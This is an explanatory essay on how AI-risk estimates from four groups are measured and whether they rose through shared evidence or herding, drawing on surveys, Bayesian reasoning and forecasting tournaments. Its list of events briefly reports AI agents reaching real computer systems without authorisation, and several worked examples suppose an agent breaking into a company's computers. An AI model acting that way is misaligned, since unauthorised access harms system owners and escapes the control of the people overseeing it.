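# Did AI risk estimates move together? Safety researchers, machine learning researchers, superforecasters and the public compared

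## The four groups and what their risk estimates measure

Since 2016 researchers have asked people to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe. Most of the estimates come from four groups: AI safety researchers, machine learning (ML) researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The groups start from different views and mostly talk to different people, and some of their estimates have gone up. If several groups became more worried because they learned the same thing about AI, an outsider has a reason to become more worried too, but the outsider learns little about AI if the groups copied each other.

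To tell whether the estimates moved together, one has to know who belongs to each group and what its members were estimating. Journalists and campaigners often compare figures that come from quite different questions.

### Who belongs to each group

AI safety researchers work on preventing harm from advanced AI. Some work at large AI companies and others at nonprofits and universities, and a few organisations, funders and online forums connect many of them. There is no membership list, so surveyors reach them through events, mailing lists and personal contacts. They give higher risk estimates than ML researchers or superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The people who speak to the press are an even narrower selection. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade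 Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania), Palisade acknowledged that it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

ML researchers here are people who publish at the main machine learning venues, most of whom do not work on safety. Their views are known mainly from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted every author they could reach from five conferences and one journal, offered $50 for a response, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic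 only as the future of AI progress, so that people already worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method acknowledges that safety researchers are probably still more likely to reply, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which is roughly the upper limit on the share who were safety researchers. The response rate for the December 2024 round was 10%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on that round published by Portfolio, adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at these venues. The ML researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in 2022 and 2023 and 10% in December 2024.

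Superforecasters are people who have forecast short-run questions with unusual accuracy, most of them in geopolitical tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with experts for a tournament on long-run risks, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was below 1%. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to decades. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

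The public's views come from opinion polls, in which a polling firm questions a sample of adults and weights the answers to match the population. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The 53% is a share of people, and choosing "somewhat likely" doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability, so comparing it with the ML researchers' 10% doesn't show that the public thinks the danger is five times greater.

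### Different events under one name

"P(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, commonly refers to at least four different quantities, which people in the field often treat as one.

| Measure | What it refers to | Who has mostly answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people alive within five years | Superforecasters and experts, in tournaments and panels |
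| AI extinction | AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | Superforecasters and experts, in the 2022 tournament |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Humans die out, or suffer a permanent and severe loss of control over their future | ML researchers and AI safety researchers |
| Concern | A respondent picks a word such as "very likely" or "extreme concern" | The public, and ML researchers on some questions |

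An AI system that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone would count under extinction or disempowerment, but under neither of the two measures above it. An engineered disease that AI helped create and that killed one person in eight would count only as a catastrophe. A group's estimate for catastrophe therefore puts no firm limit on its estimate for extinction or disempowerment, or vice versa. Press reports tend to leave out disempowerment, the second half of the ML researchers' question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes nearly all the headlines that followed the 2023 survey as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

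Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the question to different random subsets of respondents. One asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. Another named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second median should not be higher, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. But wording alone produced a difference of five percentage points, as large as the whole rise in the ML researchers' median between 2023 and December 2024.

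Statements by well-known individuals refer to other events. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this remark as evidence of concern about extinction. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Christiano may or may not have meant that people would die.

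Concern is the loosest of the four measures. In the December 2024 round, 83% of ML researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Portfolio reports both results and correctly treats them as compatible with the 10% median, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

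### Time limits and conditions

An estimate of extinction risk means little without a time frame. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects three personal estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown comes first.

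Irving's estimate is five times Hubinger's, but they may not disagree, because the estimates cover different periods. If the risk is exactly 10% in the coming decade and the danger then passes, the risk by 2100 is also 10%. If every later decade is equally dangerous, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 54% (1 − 0.9^7.4). Williams's estimate needs a similar correction because it assumes a world without regulation or slowdown. Someone who thought such a world 50% likely, and put the risk in any other world at 10%, would have an overall estimate of 40%.

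ML researchers seem to largely ignore time limits. In 2023, their median was 5% whether or not the question included the phrase "within the next 100 years", and their mean was only slightly lower with the limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%). AI Impacts treats the 100-year answer as a lower bound, since the risk over all time must be at least as high as the risk within a century.

An estimate of extinction risk by a fixed date can rise even if the forecaster's view of the danger has not changed. A forecaster might believe that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would carry a 10% risk of extinction within a few years of its arrival. If she expects HLMI in 2110, her estimate for extinction by 2100 is near zero. If she comes to expect it in 2050, her estimate rises to nearly 10%. A reader who sees only the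 two estimates will think she now considers HLMI more dangerous, when she only expects it sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, the ML researchers moved their expected date for HLMI thirteen years earlier, while their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment did not change.

### Medians and means

If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 17.6%. Nobody can answer below zero, so the low answers bunch together while a few high ones pull the mean up. ML researchers' answers follow this pattern. In 2023 their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The writer Richard Hanania reproduces a chart for December 2024 in which a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Reporters sometimes confuse the two statistics. For example, IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A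 Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives the 5% as the mean.

The mean and median also move for different reasons. If the person at 60% in the invented group goes up to 90%, the mean rises by six points and the median doesn't change. If the person at 5% goes up to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises by one point. Something close to the second case happened among ML researchers between 2023 and December 2024, when the median went from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. People often answer in round numbers, so a median tends to stay the same and then jump. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a figure of 10% or more. In December 2024, with the wordings pooled, 51% did. A fairly small number of people moving from one round answer to the next could account for the doubling.

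### Levels, shifts and the two kinds of survey

The level is a group's estimate at one date, and the shift is how much that estimate has changed by another. Levels depend heavily on who is asked and how. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers gave the audience a question adapted from the ML survey, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among ML researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, altered wording, a different answer format and the two years that had passed. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked.

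Changes in a group's estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. If surveyors use the same wording and recruit in the same way each time, whatever distorts the first answer probably distorts the second about as much, so much of the distortion cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Percentage points can still mislead, because moves from 1% to 2% and from 25% to 26% are both one point, but the first is a doubling. Log odds avoid this problem because the same evidence moves everyone equally far on that scale.

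What a shift means depends on who answered. In a repeated cross-section, surveyors put the same question at different dates to different samples of a population. In a matched panel they go back to the same people. The ML survey is a repeated cross-section, and in that design a group's median can rise although nobody changes their mind. Here is an invented field with five members at a time:

| Researcher | First survey | Second survey |
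|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | has left the field |
| B | 2% | has left the field |
| C | 5% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 10% |
| E | 30% | 30% |
| F | not yet in the field | 10% |
| G | not yet in the field | 20% |
| Median | 5% | 10% |

F and G already held their views when they joined, and A and B haven't changed theirs. A matched panel that followed A to E would have shown no movement. Survey results can also shift without anyone leaving or changing their mind, if worried people become more willing to fill in the survey after a month of bad news.

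Surveyors can partly test whether changes in who responds affect the results. In 2023 AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. This rules out the added venues as a major cause of any change in the results, but it doesn't show whether the researchers surveyed in 2023 were similar to those surveyed in 2022. Matched panels, which survey the same people each time, avoid this problem. But members drop out, they may remember their earlier answers, and after some years they no longer resemble a field that thousands of newcomers have joined.

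### Events that every group could have seen

If the groups did respond to shared evidence, the likeliest candidates are public events with known dates.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.
- May 2023: Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
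- 2025 and 2026: AI systems improved faster than many forecasters had expected. By mid-2025 language models had beaten the 2022 tournament's forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had been further off than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. During 2026 companies began to hand whole tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.
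- Summer 2026: AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), linked the incident to an old worry of safety researchers, that agents with more responsibility have more ways to do harm by accident.

The two open letters differ from the other events on the list because their signatures mainly show what other people think of AI, whereas someone who tries GPT-4 learns something about AI itself. The events also didn't reach everyone equally, since anybody could try ChatGPT but few people outside the field follow test scores.

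The dates of these events matter mainly because they show which answers came before them. The 2022 tournament closed at the end of October, a month before ChatGPT, and that year's ML survey was earlier still, so both give a baseline that predates the first event on the list. The YouGov poll of October 2025 came before the incidents of summer 2026. The fourth ML survey is the easiest to misread because its respondents answered in December 2024, a year and a half before the incidents, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Company researchers were issuing a run of warnings at the time, and newspapers reported the survey and the warnings together.

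## When parallel movement points to evidence and when to herding

Estimates in all four groups could have risen together for two reasons. Most obviously, members of every group could follow the events listed above and may have learned something from them. But people who mostly watch each other can also move together, and a table of survey medians can look the same in both cases. Using probability theory, one can calculate fairly exactly how far people with different starting views should move when they learn the same thing.

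### How the same evidence moves different estimates

Bayes' rule says how far to revise a probability after an observation. It is simplest when written in odds. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333, since a catastrophe is then one third as probable as no catastrophe. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers, and everyone agrees that such a break-in had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so everyone should triple their odds of a catastrophe.

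| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.333 | 1.000 | 50% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | 0.158 | 13.6% | 8.6 | 1.10 |
| 0.4% | 0.0040 | 0.0120 | 1.2% | 0.8 | 1.10 |

The three starting points are roughly where surveys have found AI safety researchers, ML researchers and superforecasters, although those surveys asked about different events. All three people have learned the same amount, because multiplying anyone's odds by 3 adds the logarithm of 3, or 1.10, to their log odds. In percentage points, though, the most worried person has moved about 30 times as far as the least worried, and the gap between the top two has grown from 20 points to 36. A newspaper would probably report that the groups were diverging. If the third person rounds to whole numbers, she says 0% before the break-in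 and 1% after it, and a survey with only broad answer categories might not record her change.

The direction of movement is a firmer prediction than its size. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people who agree on how probable an observation is under each hypothesis must update in the same direction, however far apart they start. One cannot raise their estimate while the other lowers theirs, even if that would bring them closer together.

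For a group, the prediction holds for the median but not for the mean. The five answers used earlier were 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. If all five people triple their odds, the answers become about 3%, 6%, 14%, 43% and 82%. The same person is still in the middle, so the odds for the median also triple. The mean rises from 17.6% to 29.4%, which is less than a doubling of the odds. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median would therefore suggest that the groups had moved by different amounts, even if everyone in both had tripled their odds.

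Equal shifts also depend on the two people having expected the event equally, and often they didn't. Two forecasters might agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI progresses quickly and 1% if it progresses slowly. One thinks fast progress is 80% likely, so her overall estimate is 8.2%. The other thinks it is 20% likely, so his is 2.8%. If both later become sure that progress is fast, both will say 10%. Her log odds will have risen by 0.22 and his by 1.35, about six times as much, because the news surprised him more. So when groups had different expectations about AI progress, shared evidence should move the more surprised group further and bring the groups closer together.

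Even when shared evidence does explain a parallel movement, an outsider should count that evidence only once. If three groups each triple their odds after the same break-in, an outsider who starts at 5% and accepts their interpretation should also triple his odds, which takes him to 13.6%. If he mistakenly treats the groups' updates as three independent discoveries, he multiplies his odds by 27 and ends at 59%. The groups' agreement does give him some assurance that the interpretation doesn't depend on one group's habits of thought.

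### How people follow each other into agreement

Two papers from 1992 showed that herds can form even among people who reason carefully.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. A hundred people arrive one after another, each with an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person sees her go in. Her tip and his cancel out, so he falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same situation. All hundred people eat at A, although between them they had overwhelming evidence for B.

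If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after her. Ignoring the tip was sensible for him, but it hid his information from the 98 people behind him.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as the point at which a person does best to copy the people before her and disregard her own information. Their model fits a public letter quite well. Suppose three researchers decide in turn whether to sign a statement that advanced AI is dangerous. Each starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and each has some private evidence that points to the correct answer two times in three.

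- Ana's evidence points to danger, so she signs. Her signature doubles the odds that the claim is true, because evidence like hers is twice as probable if it is true (two in three) as if it is false (one in three).
- Ben sees her signature and signs too. His signature tells others less than hers did. If his evidence had pointed the other way, it would have cancelled Ana's, and in this model he would have tossed a coin. He therefore signs with probability 5/6 if the claim is true and 2/3 if it is false, and his signature multiplies the odds by only 1.25.
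- Carla's evidence points to safety, which halves the odds. She multiplies 2 by 1.25 by 0.5 and gets odds of 1.25, or a probability of 56%. She signs, against her own evidence.

Carla would also have signed if her evidence had pointed to danger, so a fourth researcher learns nothing from her signature. That researcher is in the same position Carla was in, and so is everyone after that. In this model, a letter with a hundred signatures reflects the evidence of about two people.

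Bikhchandani and colleagues derive a formula for how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer. When each person's evidence is right two times in three, the cascade is wrong 29% of the time and right 71% of the time, only slightly more often than one member alone. If 101 people voted on their own evidence without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

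Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small amount of new public information can reverse them. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention other causes of conformity, such as penalties for dissenters and a wish to be like others, that don't share this weakness because they grow stronger as more people join. If a group's estimates rise fast and then collapse after minor news, that looks like a cascade, but estimates that stay high could still come from another kind of herding.

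The model is limited as a guide to risk estimates because Ana, Ben and Carla could only sign or not sign. If Carla had announced a probability instead, she would have said 56%, and the fourth researcher could have worked out what her evidence was, because she would have said 83% had it agreed with the others. This is a reason to trust numerical estimates more than signatures, since an exact number can reveal evidence that a yes-or-no choice hides. However, few survey respondents calculate a probability from evidence as Carla did, and someone who merely repeats the 10% they have heard from others in the field passes on no evidence of their own.

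### The reflection problem

When a group's median rises, we generally can't calculate from the answers alone how much of the rise came from evidence and how much from members copying each other. The economist Manski (1991) explained why in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calling this the reflection problem.

The reflection problem is named after mirrors. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains that somebody who knew nothing about optics might see a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might be making the person move, the person might be making the image move, or both might be reacting to something else, and watching for longer wouldn't show which.

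In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) distinguishes three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. They may respond to what the others do, they may respond to what the others are like, such as their background or training, or they may not influence each other at all and simply be similar or live in similar circumstances. Any of these could explain why AI safety researchers give similar estimates. They talk to each other, they work among people with a particular training, and most of them chose the job because they were already worried.

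If each member's log odds rise by an amount *e* because of evidence, plus a fraction *b* of the group's average rise, then the average rise is *e* / (1 − *b*). The division by 1 − *b* arises because each person's rise adds to the average that everyone else responds to. This is a simple case of the central equation in Manski's analysis. With this equation, three very different groups produce the same survey result.

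| Influence of the group (*b*) | Rise from evidence alone (*e*) | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Rise the survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

In the bottom row, the members have seen almost no evidence, and their influence on each other has magnified its effect tenfold. An outsider who took the survey at face value would triple their odds, when the evidence justified raising them by only about a tenth. A larger sample would measure the shift of 1.10 more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct.

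According to Manski, data on behaviour alone can't show a researcher whose behaviour people respond to. A researcher who already knows this can sometimes measure the influence, but not if the characteristics that define the group are the same ones that directly affect its behaviour, or if the two sets of characteristics are entirely unrelated. AI safety researchers are close to the first of these two cases, because worry about AI is both what brings people into the group and what the surveys measure.

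Other kinds of data are better for telling evidence from herding. Manski recommends running experiments and asking people how they think others have influenced them. For AI risk, researchers could collect written explanations of forecasts, and ask for estimates before and after people see each other's answers. Comparing separate groups also helps, because members of different groups have fewer chances to copy each other, though the comparison alone can't show how few.

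### How parallel movement and lone movement can mislead

Groups that never speak to each other may read the same newspapers. If a front-page story exaggerates an experiment, and superforecasters, ML researchers and the public all raise their estimates that week, their estimates will have moved in parallel without anyone learning anything true about AI. A famous scientist who announces a change of mind can have the same effect, and so can an open letter like the statement of May 2023. Becoming more worried because of the signatures can be reasonable, since the signatories may know things that the reader doesn't. But if the signatories had partly persuaded each other, any mistake they passed among themselves also reached every group that followed them.

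A group whose estimates move alone may still be responding to evidence. Staff at AI companies use new models before the public does, and some read test results that their employers never publish. Their estimates could rise months ahead of everyone else's for good reasons.

How far people should move depends on whether they understand the evidence as well as whether they have seen it. Consider a test result that, like the break-in, has a 60% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. An expert who knows that the test is sound triples her odds of catastrophe. A layperson who has read the same report thinks there is an even chance that the test is worthless, in which case the result would have appeared 40% of the time regardless. For him, the result has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. His likelihood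 ratio is therefore only 1.7, and he moves less than half as far as the expert in log odds. Someone who has no idea what the test measures shouldn't move at all.

If the leading group saw or understood the evidence first, the others should catch up when the evidence reaches them in a form they can judge. But they would also catch up if they were copying the leaders. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether the later groups changed their estimates after the evidence came out or after the leaders' opinions became public, and surveys a year or more apart rarely show that.

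Groups can also move in opposite directions without anyone making a mistake. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished game of chess. Alice and Bob agree that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but differ on a background fact that determines what the position implies about Smith.

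A 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous is closer to the case of AI risk. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown at a nuclear plant that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is dangerous. Plous attributed this to biased reasoning, but Jern and colleagues suggest that it might have been reasonable. Someone who assumes that every technology sometimes breaks down will see a contained breakdown as normal for a safe plant, while someone who thinks a safe plant doesn't break down will see it as a warning.

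People could disagree in this way if an AI agent broke into a computer system and engineers stopped it within days. Suppose one group thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, while another thinks it is half as likely, because a really dangerous system would have been harder to stop. If the first group starts at 25% and the second at 5%, the first rises to 50% and the second falls to 2.6%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same news. An outsider learns that the groups disagree about what early failures mean, but can't use their movements as evidence until he has his own view on that question.

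This sort of divergence can arise without specially chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues simulated pairs of reasoners who agreed on how the facts were connected but had different background beliefs. With probabilities set at random, between 5% and 12% of the pairs moved apart, depending on the set-up.

They also tested whether real people behave this way. They recruited 417 participants online and showed them how many of 1,000 earlier patients had had each of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Participants said which class a new patient's disease probably belonged to and how sure they were, then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The second test was probably wrong, so participants should have become more confident. Among those who also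 had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control version where the tests identified only the class. In a third version, where the pattern of common and rare diseases meant that participants should have become less confident, 63% did, compared with 39% in the control. People moved in the direction Bayes' rule implied more often than chance would explain, but in every version many did something else.

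This argument can excuse only so much divergence. *Rational Polarization* points out that, on the usual Bayesian assumptions, a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she is at 25% and thinks there is an even chance that next year's news will take her to 50%, she must think that otherwise it will take her to zero. So two groups may rationally move apart after an event, but neither should be able to predict which way it will move. On the same assumptions, someone who is sure that the next AI incident will make her more worried should be more worried already. The paper rejects these assumptions, however, and defends some predictable polarization as rational.

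### Experiments on opposed groups

Political scientists have directly tested many times whether opposed groups usually move together or apart when they receive the same information. For decades the best-known result came from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards supporters believed in deterrence more strongly and opponents less strongly. Many readers took this to mean that evidence drives opposed groups further apart.

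The design was weak because everyone read both studies, which left no comparison group, and participants rated how much their own views had changed on a scale from −8 to +8. Guess and Coppock (2020) redesigned the experiment to randomly assign the evidence each participant saw. For the 682 online respondents in the analysis, they examined both views on the death penalty and self-reported changes in those views. The original conclusion did not hold up under the stronger design.

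Coppock (2021) combines this study with others for a total of 23 survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft of a book published the following year. The subjects include immigration, gun control, free trade and the minimum wage. He concludes that people on opposite sides respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount. The movements are small and the original disagreement remains. An argument for immigration slightly raises support among both those who already favour it and those who oppose it, and an argument against it lowers support in both groups. Coppock admits that this can't be true of all people and all messages, but he thinks the evidence that unwelcome facts strengthen people's original views comes from poorly designed studies.

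In experiments, opposed groups normally move together, so it is sensible to expect the same of the AI groups by default. A group that stays still while others move therefore needs some explanation.

One important difference between the experiments and the AI case is that Coppock's participants were close to the middle of the scale on many questions, where equal shifts in log odds are also almost equal shifts in percentage points. If evidence multiplies the odds by 1.2, someone at 40% goes to 44.4% and someone at 60% goes to 64.3%, a rise of just over four points each, but someone at 0.4% goes only to 0.48%. For estimates as low as the superforecasters', moving "by about the same amount" makes sense only in log odds.

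The experimenters also decided what people read, whereas groups outside the laboratory choose their own reading. Coppock suspects that what people come across, along with signals about what their own side thinks, explains much of why groups' views differ. An AI safety researcher and a member of the public might respond similarly to a report on a dangerous AI model, but the safety researcher is far more likely to read it.

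### What to look for

No single observation can show whether a group responded to evidence or to other people, but several together can make one explanation much more likely. The direction and timing of changes in the estimates are the easiest to check. Comparing the size of the changes requires log odds, for the reasons above. Only forecasts made before an event can show who was surprised by it, and the 2022 tournament collected some of these when it asked about future AI test scores.

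The spread of answers within a group is a less obvious sign. When the five people at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60% all tripled their odds, the most worried person's odds remained about 150 times the least worried person's. Suppose instead that no evidence arrives, but the person at 20% is well respected and everyone else moves halfway towards her in log odds. The answers become 4.8%, 6.7%, 10.3%, 20% and 38%. The median has doubled, but the most worried person's odds are now only about 12 times the least worried person's. A reader who saw only the medians would think the group had received new evidence.

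Evidence can also bring estimates closer together without herding, as it did for the two forecasters who had disagreed about the speed of AI progress. A narrower spread points more strongly to herding if the members who moved furthest had no special reason to be surprised by the evidence.

The table shows what to expect if groups respond to shared evidence, if members of one group follow each other, and if all the groups follow the same famous people or news coverage.

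| Sign | Shared evidence | Herding inside one group | All groups follow the same voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The same in every group that reads the evidence the same way | One group moves and the others stay roughly where they were | The same in every group that trusts those voices |
| Timing | After the event itself, and earlier for people with early access | After respected members announce new views, with or without an outside event | After the statement or the news coverage |
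| Size in log odds | Similar across groups that expected the event equally | Large in one group and close to zero elsewhere | Largest where trust in the voices is greatest |
| Did the more surprised group move further? | Yes | Only by coincidence | Only by coincidence, though groups far from the voices' own estimate may move further |
| Spread within a group, in log odds | Unchanged if members expected the same things, narrower if they didn't | Narrower, around the estimates of respected members | Narrower, around whatever figure the voices gave |

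## Tournaments that set superforecasters against experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters and experts on the same teams and paid them to persuade each other about the gravest risks to humanity. Estimates made before and after such a debate help show whether people changed their minds because of evidence or because they followed the group. The institute ran a smaller, more intensive debate about AI in 2023, and in 2025 it checked which of the 2022 forecasts had come true.

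### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the two numbers, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. Around 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others in nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general.

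Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the tournament's AI experts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as a mix that included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks, so the group doesn't correspond exactly to either machine learning researchers or AI safety researchers.

In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams, and later worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments for high and low forecasts, and members could revise their own forecasts throughout. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

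The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasion, with prizes for good written explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. For example, a participant might put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10%, but guess that the typical superforecaster will say 0.5% and the typical expert 4%. Only the two guesses affect her score, so she can be rewarded for knowing the majority view without adopting it, although the method does give everyone a reason to find out what the others believe.

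### The forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for AI, as Hadshar reports them.

| Event and group | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

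For 2100, the experts' odds of a catastrophe were about six times the superforecasters', and their odds of extinction about eight times. To reach the experts' estimates, the median superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about six for catastrophe and eight for extinction. The groups differed far more about the near future, so part of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI becomes dangerous. The experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', compared with seven times for 2050.

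In the teams' summaries, participants with low forecasts doubted that existing methods would lead to very advanced AI, and pointed out that earlier predictions about AI had often failed. They also argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Those with high forecasts replied that AI had recently progressed faster than people predicted, and that an AI could use many means, such as an engineered disease or an attack on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Faster progress in AI bears directly on the sceptics' doubts about existing methods, but hardly at all on their argument about remote populations.

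Superforecasters considered AI risk important despite their low estimates of it. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion and gave more to nuclear risk than to AI.

### Why so few people changed their minds

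The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active and despite financial incentives to persuade others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, concludes that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

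The two groups' medians stayed apart, though they should have converged if superforecasters readily deferred to experts, or experts to people with better forecasting records. Simple deference to experts is therefore a less likely explanation for any later rise in superforecasters' estimates. Herding within each group is still possible, since a superforecaster who ignores the experts may follow other superforecasters. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

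The tournament was also a fairly weak test of social pressure. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another kept wishing for video calls. People in such conditions feel little pressure to agree and have little chance of hearing a good argument properly, and either could explain the lack of movement.

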